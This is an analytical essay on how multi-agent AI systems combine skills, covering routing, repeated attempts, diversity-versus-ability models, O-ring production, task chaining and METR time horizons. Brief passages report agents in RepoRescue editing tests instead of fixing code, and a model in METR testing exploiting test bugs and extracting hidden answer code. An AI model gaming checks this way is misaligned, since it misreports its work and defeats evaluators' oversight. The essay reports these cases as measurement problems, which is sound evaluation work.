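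Others have found even less benefit from routing. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models, reports that several recent routers, including commercial ones, don't reliably beat a simple baseline. Chen used the language model GPT-5-mini as the router and gave it a summary of every model's strengths. It sent every question to the model that was best on average, so the system followed the strongest-member rule instead of the coverage rule.

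All these routers choose between models that answer similar questions in similar ways. Choosing between agents with different tools should be easier. For example, a request for today's share price has to go to the agent that can search the web, and the router can identify that agent without any subtle prediction.

### Recognising a right answer afterwards

A system can avoid predicting who will succeed by letting everyone try and keeping whatever works. The members needn't even be different. If one model solves a problem with probability $p$ and makes $k$ independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

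$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For $p = 0.2$ and ten attempts, that is 89%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much repeated attempts helped the models of that time. A DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues in a software benchmark on its first attempt. With five attempts per issue, at least one succeeded on 29.6% of the issues, and with 250 attempts, at least one succeeded on 56%. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also cost about a quarter as much as one attempt by GPT-4o, which solved 24%.

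These gains are large but far below what the formula gives for $p = 0.159$, which is 58% after five attempts and almost 100% after 250. The formula holds for each problem separately, and $p$ varies between problems. A model with a 32% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest averages 16%, but its coverage cannot exceed 50%. In the extreme case, a family of small models called Pythia solved none of a set of programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each one.

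To estimate coverage without rerunning everything for each $k$, Brown and colleagues make $N$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

With 2 correct attempts out of 10 and $k = 3$, this gives 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. They then average the results over all the problems.

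Coverage counts as capability only if someone can recognise the correct attempt. Ten thousand different guesses at a four-digit code have a coverage of 100%, but without a lock to try them on, nobody can tell which one is right. In some of Brown and colleagues' experiments, software tests and programs that check mathematical proofs identify the correct attempts. Word problems in mathematics have no such check. On these, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000, but the success rate of the best automatic method for choosing a final answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

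Even a fairly good checker can pass mostly wrong answers when right answers are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and a checker passes all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Then only about one in six of the answers it passes is right.

Software tests aren't always reliable checks either. In RepoRescue, some agents edited the tests instead of repairing the code. Counting only repairs to the code itself eliminated between 38% and 53% of the Claude Code systems' apparent successes. Language models have a different weakness as checkers. When Kim and colleagues had models judge each other's answers, the judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves, so they overrated weaker models, especially those from the same developer. A system that uses related models to generate and check answers will tend to miss the errors they share.

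### Diversity against ability

If its members' skills overlap, a team of the highest scorers may be able to do fewer things in total than a more varied team with lower scores. Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument for choosing variety in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, using a computer simulation and a theorem.

The simulated problem is a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find a high one. An agent is a list of three step sizes, such as (1, 4, 11). That agent looks 1 point ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with 4 and 11, and repeats until none of the three steps helps. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. With step sizes up to 12, teams of the ten best agents averaged 92.56, and teams of ten random agents averaged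 94.53. The best agents tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

A relay team can get stuck only at a point where every member is stuck, much as a task lies outside the union only if every member fails at it. But a relay team can also do things that no member can do alone. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, in increasing order of value. One agent can move from a to b and from c to d, and another can move from b to c. Starting at a, neither agent can reach d alone, but they can reach it together.

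Hong and Page's theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that at least one agent can improve on any given solution short of the best, and that one agent is better on average than the rest. It concludes that, for suitable group sizes, a randomly drawn group almost certainly beats a group of the best individuals from a larger pool.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a 2014 article in a mathematics journal, Thompson objected that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have equal value, and the corrected proof depends on unlimited copies of each agent. Thompson illustrates this with six agents picked by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six agents, who by assumption always find the best solution together. Ten thousand rolls will include the top agent more than fifty times, so "the best fifty" are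 all copies of that agent. In this model fifty copies do no better than one, so they lose to the diverse group, which includes every agent.

Thompson also rejected the simulation as evidence for diversity. She attributed the result to randomness, which often improves algorithms. To test this, she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the median random team.

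The replies have partly succeeded. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but saw value in her point about randomness. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended diversity as the explanation. The most useful reply is an experiment by Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Hong and Page's measure treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams without using chance, giving each team as many different step sizes as possible. These teams clearly beat the random ones, which is good evidence that coverage, not randomness, explains the result.

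Grim and colleagues also found limits to it. They repeated the original simulation on 1,000 random circles, and the random team won on 97.6% of them. But on such circles a high score is luck, because an agent that does well on one does no better than average on the next. When neighbouring points had similar values, skill carried over between problems. Once the values were smooth enough, teams of the best agents won narrowly (0.760 to 0.756 in one setting). A wider range of possible step sizes gave the advantage back to the random teams.

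Thompson seems right that the theorem adds little to its assumptions, but wrong about why the random teams win. Two of the theorem's assumptions also fit language models badly. The first is that copies of one agent are useless to each other, whereas the outputs of a language model's copies vary, and repeated attempts raise coverage. The second is that all of Hong and Page's agents see the true value of every solution they look at, which gives the team a perfect checker.

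### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues make the most ambitious use of the coverage rule. They think the first general intelligence could be a patchwork AGI, a network of individually limited agents. They define AGI as the ability to do any task that people routinely do, and their argument has roughly four premises.

The first premise is that agents have complementary skills. Current models can reason at the level of a doctoral student and then make a mistake on something easy, and agents have different gaps because they use different tools and control software. Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to preserve this variety, since a cheap specialist is often good enough and a frontier model costs too much for most jobs. The measured unions support the premise up to a point. But the union still lacks any skill that every agent lacks, and agents fail on the same tasks more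 often than they would if their failures were independent.

The second premise is that tasks can reach the right agent. An orchestrator could route them, or agents could look each other up in a directory and buy or borrow the skills they need. The routing experiments suggest that routing works when the choice depends on which agent has which tool, but works poorly when similar models differ only in which questions they happen to get right.

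Agents must also be able to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, may matter as much as progress in the agents' own skills.

The last premise is that transaction costs are low, meaning that it costs little to find, connect and deploy another agent. If these costs stay high, the network remains sparse and general ability arrives later, if at all. Electricity and computers took time to raise productivity because firms first had to reorganise around them. If standards bring the costs close to zero, adoption could happen faster than safety measures can be put in place. The premises do not determine whether general ability would emerge gradually or suddenly.

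The financial report that their four agents produce together goes beyond the coverage rule as defined so far, because it isn't in any $T_i$. What the agents pool is skills. If $K_i$ is the set of skills that agent $i$ has and $S$ is the set that a task requires, the two ideas differ as follows:

$$\text{union of tasks: } S \subseteq K_i \text{ for some } i \qquad\qquad \text{pooled skills: } S \subseteq K_1 \cup \dots \cup K_n$$

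Four agents with one skill each can do four kinds of task under the first condition and 15 under the second, one for every combination of skills. Ten agents can do 10 under the first and 1,023 under the second. Most of a patchwork's range would therefore come from tasks that need several skills. Routing alone isn't enough for those tasks, because each agent also has to pass on its result in a form the next one can use.

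Tomašev and colleagues propose to recognise a patchwork AGI by whether the network routinely solves tasks that no single member can solve, across enough different fields. This test would identify the financial-report team. It would miss a network that could do everything people routinely do by sending each task to the one specialist able to handle it, even though such a network meets their definition of AGI.

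## The system is limited by its weakest part

Four agents with different skills can produce a financial report that none could produce alone, but any one of them can ruin it. People say such a team is only as strong as its weakest link, but they use the phrase for two rules that lead to different predictions.

The minimum rule takes the phrase literally. For components with scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it predicts

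$$C = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Economists call a system limited by its weakest part a Leontief process, after Wassily Leontief. The model fits work that has to pass through every part. If one agent can read 50 company filings an hour and the next can summarise only 20, the pair gets through 20 an hour, and speeding up the first agent would not raise that rate.

The O-ring rule multiplies the components' scores, so every component affects the result.

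### Kremer's production function

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes a firm whose product requires $n$ tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's quality, $q_i$, is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after that worker has done the task. Expected output is

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB$$

Here $k$ is the amount of capital, $\alpha$ sets how strongly output responds to capital, and $B$ is the output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Two teams with the same equipment and number of tasks differ only in the product of the qualities.

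A worker with a quality of 0.95 might do the job perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise make the product worthless, or might always leave the product with 95% of its value. The O-ring rule is therefore broader than chained reliability, in which each step either succeeds or fails. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that a firm can't substitute quantity for quality, for example by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones.

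The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger. It had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because the launch took place at a temperature that made one of them, the O-ring seals, malfunction. The accident fits the minimum rule equally well, because both formulas give zero when one component is at zero. The rules diverge when the weak component partly works, as in this example with five roles:

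| Situation | O-ring rule | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| All five roles at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| One role at 0.5, four at 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| One role at 0.5, one at 0.99, three at 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| One role at 0.5, four at 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| One role at 0.54, four at 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Under the O-ring rule, improving any role by 1% raises output by 1%, so the weakest role matters no more than the others in percentage terms. An improvement of fixed size still helps most in the weakest role, since adding 0.04 is an 8% improvement on 0.5 but only a 4% improvement on 0.95. Under the minimum rule, improving the strong roles does not raise output at all. The two rules predict nearly the same output when the other roles are close to perfect (0.48 under the O-ring rule and 0.50 under the minimum rule), which may be why people often treat them as one rule.

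### Grouping strong with strong

Kremer's main result is that firms will group workers of similar skill. Under the O-ring rule, a better worker in one role adds value in proportion to the product of the qualities in all the other roles, so the firm with the best staff can afford to pay the most for the next good worker. Suppose two workers with a quality of 0.9 and two with a quality of 0.5 form two pairs. The table gives the combined output of both pairs.

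| How a pair's output depends on its members | Strong with strong, weak with weak | Two mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| O-ring rule | 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 |
| Minimum rule | 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.40 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| One backs up the other | 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 | 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 |

Both weakest-link rules favour grouping workers of similar skill, so seeing firms do this wouldn't show which rule is right. The result reverses when one worker can back up another. In Kremer's example, an aeroplane has two pilots, and one takes over if the other fails. The best arrangement then pairs the most skilled pilots with the least skilled.

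Unlike an employer, someone who builds an agent system can run the best model in every role, limited only by cost. Under the O-ring rule, raising the quality of one of five roles from 0.5 to 0.95 adds 0.37 to output if the other four are at 0.95, but only 0.03 if they are at 0.5. It therefore makes little sense to pay for one excellent component in an otherwise poor system.

Kremer also considers tasks that workers do in sequence, where they can spot a ruined item before putting more work into it. In Rembrandt's workshop, assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. In this version of the model, the best workers go last, because a late mistake destroys more value.

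The same reasoning can save an agent system computing time. Suppose 100 jobs have to pass through two agents, one that succeeds 90% of the time and another that succeeds 50% of the time, and the system drops any job that the first agent fails. About 45 jobs succeed in either order. If the weaker agent goes first, the stronger agent handles only 50 jobs, for a total of 150 attempts. In the other order, the total is 190.

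### Replacing one component

An experimenter can find out which rule a system follows by replacing a component other than the weakest and measuring the system again. The minimum rule predicts no change as long as the replacement is still better than the weakest component, while the O-ring rule predicts that the system's score will change by the same percentage as the component's. Upgrading the weakest component wouldn't distinguish the rules, because both predict an improvement.

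A downgrade is much easier to detect than an upgrade. In the five-role example, raising a strong role from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the O-ring prediction from 0.407 to 0.424. An experimenter would need about 13,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Cutting the same role from 0.95 to 0.5 lowers the prediction from 0.407 to 0.214, and the experimenter would need only about 90 runs of each version to detect that. The minimum rule predicts 0.5 both before and after the cut.

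Testing two roles together avoids having to know the component scores. The experimenter puts a strong or a weak model in each role and measures all four combinations. Let $S_{sw}$ be the system's score with the strong model in the first role and the weak model in the second, and so on. If each model is about as good in one role as in the other, the rules predict

$$\text{minimum: } S_{sw} = S_{ws} = S_{ww} \qquad\qquad \text{O-ring: } S_{ss} \times S_{ww} = S_{sw} \times S_{ws}$$

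If a system has two parts, each with a quality of 0.9 (strong) or 0.5 (weak), the O-ring rule predicts a system quality of 0.81 when both parts are strong, 0.45 when one is weak and 0.25 when both are weak. The minimum rule predicts 0.9 when both are strong and 0.5 otherwise. A second weak part therefore makes the system worse under the O-ring rule but not under the minimum rule.

A chain whose parts fail on the same jobs performs like its weakest part. A result that favours the minimum rule could therefore mean either that only the worst part matters or that the parts share their failures. To tell which, the experimenter has to record the jobs each part fails on.

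### Swapped orchestrators and sub-agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues, describes an experiment close to this one. (This is not the Kim who measured correlated errors.) The study compares 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. Most of its teams use one model throughout, but the researchers also tried 13 mixed teams on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires agents to gather information from several websites.

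In seven of these teams, an orchestrator directed three sub-agents for up to five rounds. Six of the seven combined a strong model with a weak one from the same developer: GPT-5 with GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.0 Flash, or Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 3.7.

| Developer | All strong | Strong orchestrator, weak sub-agents | Weak orchestrator, strong sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
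| OpenAI | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| Google | 37% | 18% | 23% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 37% | 42% |

For OpenAI and Google, a weak model in either position substantially lowered the score. Replacing the orchestrator with a weak model while keeping the same three sub-agents cut the score by 38% in both cases. A team of this kind does not perform at the level of its strongest member.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the ability of the sub-agents matters more than that of the orchestrator, because strong sub-agents gave the better result in all three families. The evidence is weak. The differences are 2, 5 and 5 percentage points, and a score near 20% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. The comparison is also between three strong sub-agents and one strong orchestrator, so it can't show that an individual sub-agent matters more than an orchestrator.

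These scores also don't show which of the two weakest-link rules holds, since both predict a lower score when one role gets a weak model. Their predictions differ for an all-weak team, which this comparison doesn't include. For OpenAI's models, the minimum rule predicts that this team would score about 20%, like the mixed teams, whereas the O-ring rule predicts about 12% (0.19 × 0.21 / 0.34).

The Anthropic results are harder to interpret because the paper gives two different baseline figures for the all-strong team. Its table of mixed teams implies 43%, one point above the team with a weak orchestrator, which would mean that the weaker orchestrator made almost no difference. A chart caption gives 32%, ten points below that team, which would mean that the weaker orchestrator helped.

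The seventh team had no weak model. Gemini 2.5 Pro directed three GPT-5 sub-agents, and the team scored 17%, the lowest result of the seven and half of what GPT-5 scored when it filled every role. Neither weakest-link rule predicts this from the strength of the models. Perhaps one model wrote instructions that the other handled badly. This is only one team, but if a mismatch between two strong models can lower a score that much, the weak models may account for only part of the losses in the other mixed teams.

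Weak models did much less harm in the remaining six teams, which had no orchestrator. In these teams, three agents debated for three rounds and voted.

| Developer | Three strong | Two strong, one weak | One strong, two weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 56% | 51% |
| Google | 43% | 47% | 37% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 45% | 48% |

On average, the mixed teams scored 2 points higher than the all-strong ones, a difference well within the margin of error. A single GPT-5 agent with two GPT-5 nano partners did as well as three GPT-5 agents. The orchestrated teams used the same models and benchmark, so the way each team combined its agents' work probably explains why weak models did so much damage there and almost none in the debates. Agents in a debate can ignore a poor contribution, whereas an orchestrator with three poor sub-agents has only their work to use.

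### A measure of AGI that penalises weak skills

Some researchers apply the weakest-link idea to the skills of a single model. The coherence-based score that Fourati calculated for GPT-5 is the generalised mean $M_p$ of its ten skill scores, averaged over exponents from −1 to 1:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve". An evenly skilled model's score equals its plain average, and an uneven model's score is lower.

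| Model | Plain average ($p = 1$) | $p = 0.5$ | Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's plain average is about twice GPT-4's, and its coherence-based score is more than three times as high. Fourati considered using only the lowest skill score but rejected that measure because it would change only when the worst skill improved. Both models score zero on at least one skill, so it would show no progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

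Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in long-term memory storage, which rises from 0% to 30%. The plain average would rise by just 3 points, to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to roughly 55%. This modest improvement in memory would therefore add more to the geometric mean than all the other differences between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that it agrees better than the plain average with difficult reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the measure's 24% than to the plain average of 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale, and an easier set of puzzles could have matched the plain average instead. A better test would be to improve a model's worst skill and see whether its performance on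 varied work rises as much as the formula predicts.

### Getting round a weak part

GPT-5's zero for memory storage would be disastrous if every task needed long-term memory and the model had to supply it, but an agent can save notes to a file and read them the next day. This memory is imperfect because the model still has to decide what to write down and find it again later. Even so, a model's score for a skill can be a poor guide to how well a system does the same job.

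The minimum rule can take account of this if it compares roles instead of components. Let $W_r$ be the set of available ways to fill role $r$, such as a model, a piece of software or a person, and let $x_j$ be the quality of option $j$. Then

$$C = \min_{r}\; \max_{j \in W_r} x_j$$

The system uses the best option for each role, and the role filled worst limits the whole system. Suppose the role at 0.5 in the five-role example is arithmetic, and a calculator does it at 0.99. The minimum then rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the level of the other four roles, which now set the limit. The O-ring prediction rises from 0.41 to 0.81.

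Replacing a weak part helps only if the system uses the replacement. An agent that relies on its own mental arithmetic gains nothing from a calculator. The replacement must also do the whole job. A calculator adds up the figures correctly but can't check whether they come from the right year, so an agent that often picks the wrong year remains a weak part.

Some roles don't need a good component. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* divides an economy into O-ring jobs, where skill in one role makes skill in the others more valuable, and "Foolproof" jobs, where two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one. Agent systems probably contain both kinds. Two mediocre search agents that look in different places may find as many filings as one good agent, but two mediocre summaries don't replace a good one. If so, assuming that the weakest part limits the system in every role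 would overstate how much a weak search agent reduces the system's capability.

### Bottlenecks in the economics of automation

*We Won't Be Missed*, a 2025 working paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, defines a bottleneck in a way that covers both weakest-link rules. A type of work is a bottleneck if, whenever total output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of an additional unit of it also grows without limit. Bara (2025) restates this definition in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*.

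Suppose an economy uses cognitive work $X_c$ and physical work $X_p$, and $X_p$ stays at 1 while AI raises $X_c$ from 100 to 10,000. If output is the minimum of the two, it stays at 1. If output is $\sqrt{X_c X_p}$, it rises from 10 to 100, and the value of another unit of physical work also rises tenfold. Physical work is a bottleneck in both cases, but it caps output only in the first. If output is the sum $X_c + X_p$, another unit of physical work is always worth 1, so physical work isn't a bottleneck.

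In Restrepo's model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, and the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. Bara objects that some physical tasks may take far more computing power to automate, or may be impossible to automate at all. If the physical work in the square-root example stays with people, they keep half of all income however much cognitive work the machines do. Using rough guesses for the costs, Bara calculates that cognitive work becomes automatable after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. Those dates depend almost entirely on the guesses, but Bara's underlying point that not every bottleneck can be bypassed is fair.

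*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) argues that common forecasts of job losses overlook this kind of dependence between tasks. The forecasts typically estimate how exposed each task in a job is to AI, then average the results. If the tasks complement each other, the average overstates how many workers AI will displace, because automating some tasks makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

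In Gans and Goldfarb's model, output is the product of the task qualities, and a worker has a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spreads the freed time across the others, which they call the "focus" mechanism. Suppose a worker does five tasks at a quality of 0.8 each, for an output of 0.33. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 0.7 and the extra time lifts the other four to 0.85, output rises to 0.37, even though the machine is worse than the worker at the task it took.

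The same thing can happen in an agent system, where an agent with fewer duties may do the remaining ones better. This complicates the swap experiments, which assume that replacing one component doesn't change the quality of the others. For example, a new sub-agent whose answers are half as long might also improve the orchestrator's work.

### When AI gets a step that people do better

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) combines the two weakest-link rules in one model. A firm must complete every step in a sequence to produce each unit of output, as in a Leontief process. It can give each step to a person or to AI. Consecutive AI steps form a chain, and a person checks only the output of the last one. The AI has to get every step in the chain right, so each added step lowers the chance of success, much as in the O-ring model.

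Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The AI might do the middle three steps as one chain, with the data scientist checking only the draft report.

A chain can include a step that a person would do better. Suppose an AI drafts a good report 90% of the time and builds a good analysis 80% of the time, and its running time is negligible. Checking the AI's work takes 20 minutes, and a worker reruns the AI until the result passes. A person can build the analysis in 15 minutes.

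| Arrangement | Expected human time |
|---|---|
| Analysis only, by a person | 15 minutes |
| Analysis only, by AI, with its own check | 20 / 0.8 = 25 minutes |
| Analysis by a person, then report by AI | 15 + 20 / 0.9 = 37 minutes |
| Analysis and report by AI, with one check | 20 / (0.8 × 0.9) = 28 minutes |

Adding the analysis to the chain saves 15 minutes of human work and adds only about 6 minutes of reruns, because the report needs a check in any case. The person is the better choice for the analysis alone, so a firm that gave each step to whoever was best at it would give the analysis to the person and waste 9 minutes per report.

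The example relies on Demirer and colleagues' explicit assumption that checking a report takes the same effort whether or not the AI also did the analysis behind it. In practice, a checker who hasn't seen the analysis may need longer to find a mistake in it. If the check took 30 minutes instead of 20, the chain would take 42 minutes, and the person would save time by doing the analysis themselves.

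The model also implies that AI can improve for a long time with little effect and then suddenly change how a firm works. In the example with 20-minute checks, raising the AI's success rate on the analysis from 30% to 55% changes nothing, because the person still does the analysis. Above about 60%, the chain becomes cheaper, so the firm hands over the whole step.

The position of the steps that AI can do matters as well as their number. If AI can do three steps out of six, one check can cover all three when they are consecutive, but each needs its own check when they alternate with human steps. A firm may therefore gain much more from automating one job than another, even if AI can do the same share of the steps in both.

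Demirer and colleagues tested these predictions by matching lists of work tasks to records of AI use from Anthropic's Economic Index. They took the order of the steps from a standard catalogue of business processes and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. Steps done by AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance. AI was more likely to do a given type of step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps. It did a smaller share of the steps in workflows where the steps suited to AI were scattered.

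These patterns fit the chaining model, but they could have other causes. Neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so an AI that can do one can often do the next. This would create clusters even if nobody saved any time on checks. Comparing similar steps in different workflows removes part of that problem, but people in some occupations may still use AI for more of their work, which would also make a step and its neighbours more likely to be done by AI together.

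## Success over a chain of steps

In Demirer and colleagues' model, every step that a firm adds to an AI chain lowers the chance that the chain succeeds. Let $A_i$ be the event that step $i$ succeeds. For a chain of $s$ steps,

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_s \mid A_1, \dots, A_{s-1})$$

Each factor is the chance of getting a step right when every earlier step was right. This equation holds for any chain. If the steps are independent, earlier results don't affect later ones, so each factor is just that step's own success rate. If every step also has the same success rate $p$, the product becomes

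$$P(\text{all succeed}) = p^s$$

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets 90% of its steps right has about a 50% chance of completing six or seven in a row. At 99%, it has about the same chance of completing 69, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets it complete a chain about ten times longer.

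The formula relies on four assumptions. The next table shows what happens to a ten-step chain with an average success rate of 90% per step when one of these assumptions is false.

| Assumption | Example of a violation | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None violated | | 35% |
| Every step is necessary | Two of the ten steps don't affect the result | 43% |
| Errors are independent | All the errors fall on the same jobs | 90% |
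| Steps have equal error rates | Five steps succeed 99% of the time and five 81% | 33% |
| There is no recovery | The agent repairs half its errors in time | 60% |

Differences in success rate between steps within a job have little effect here, but differences between jobs have a large effect. Suppose that every step succeeds 99% of the time in half the jobs and 81% of the time in the other half, so the average is still 90%. The easy jobs then succeed 90% of the time and the hard ones 12%, so 51% of all jobs succeed. Applying the formula to the average step still gives 35%.

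### From steps to half-lives

Few real tasks come with a list of equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI models, timed skilled professionals on software tasks that took from one second to 30 hours (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). The researchers ran each AI agent about eight times on each of 170 tasks and fitted a curve to its success rate at different task lengths.

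An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a fraction of that time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. He suggested that an agent has a roughly constant hazard, meaning that it runs the same risk of failure in each minute of human working time, given that it hasn't failed already. To get from steps to this model, divide a task of $t$ minutes into short steps of $\Delta$ minutes, each with a probability $\lambda\Delta$ of failure. The chance of getting through all $t/\Delta$ steps is

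$$(1 - \lambda\Delta)^{t/\Delta} \;\longrightarrow\; e^{-\lambda t} \quad \text{as } \Delta \to 0$$

Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, and like them the agent has a half-life. Its half-life is its 50% horizon, $T_{50} = \ln 2 / \lambda$, so

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 50% chance of getting through Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

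The model also predicts how the horizon shrinks when a user wants more reliability. The length at which an agent succeeds with probability $q$ is

$$T_q = \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}\, T_{50}$$

For $q = 0.8$ this is $0.322\,T_{50}$, or about a third of the 50% horizon. This is consistent with the chance of completing three stretches of work in a row at 80% each, which is 0.8³, or 51%. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Moving from 99% to 99.9% divides the horizon by ten again. If horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, an agent's 99.9% horizon reaches any given length about two years after the 99% horizon does. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would make the delay about 13 months.

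A system whose agents do different kinds of work has several half-lives. If a task needs $t_1$ minutes of work with half-life $T_1$ and $t_2$ minutes of work with half-life $T_2$, and the failures are independent, the system's success rate is $2^{-(t_1/T_1 + t_2/T_2)}$. The half-lives can be very different. METR (2026) found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours for programming and two minutes for clicking through a website. It has an 84% chance of completing half an hour of programming but only a 71% chance of completing one minute on the website, so it completes both 59% of the time.

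### Measured 80% horizons

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts a factor of 3.1. Ord considered the difference small enough to be noise for the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since then, the gap between the two horizons has grown for some leading models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures for one of them. METR's first estimates for its successor, from February 2026, are even further apart.

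| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 13.8 |

The 50% figures for recent models are very imprecise. METR later corrected a mistake in its analysis, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model could do some of the hardest tasks, so the tests put no firm upper limit on its ability. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

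Errors in the human times probably exaggerate the gap too. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and lengthen their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it stressed that both figures are very uncertain. Together, these changes would shrink a tenfold gap to about sixfold, which is still about twice the gap expected under a constant hazard.

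Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, so its measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers counted those runs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, should help with the upper limit, since Newsroom America reports that it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

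OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a test that doesn't depend on METR's tasks, because it estimates how often agents completed the company's own real research tasks without help.

| Human time required | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The longer tasks are about twice as long, so with a constant hazard their success rate would be the square of the shorter tasks' rate, or about 5% in March and 21% in October. Both actual rates are well above these figures. Success falls with length, but more slowly than it would if every minute of every task carried the same risk.

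### Hazards that seem to decline

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve adds a shape $k$ to the constant-hazard model:

$$S(t) = \exp\left\{-(t/c)^k\right\}$$

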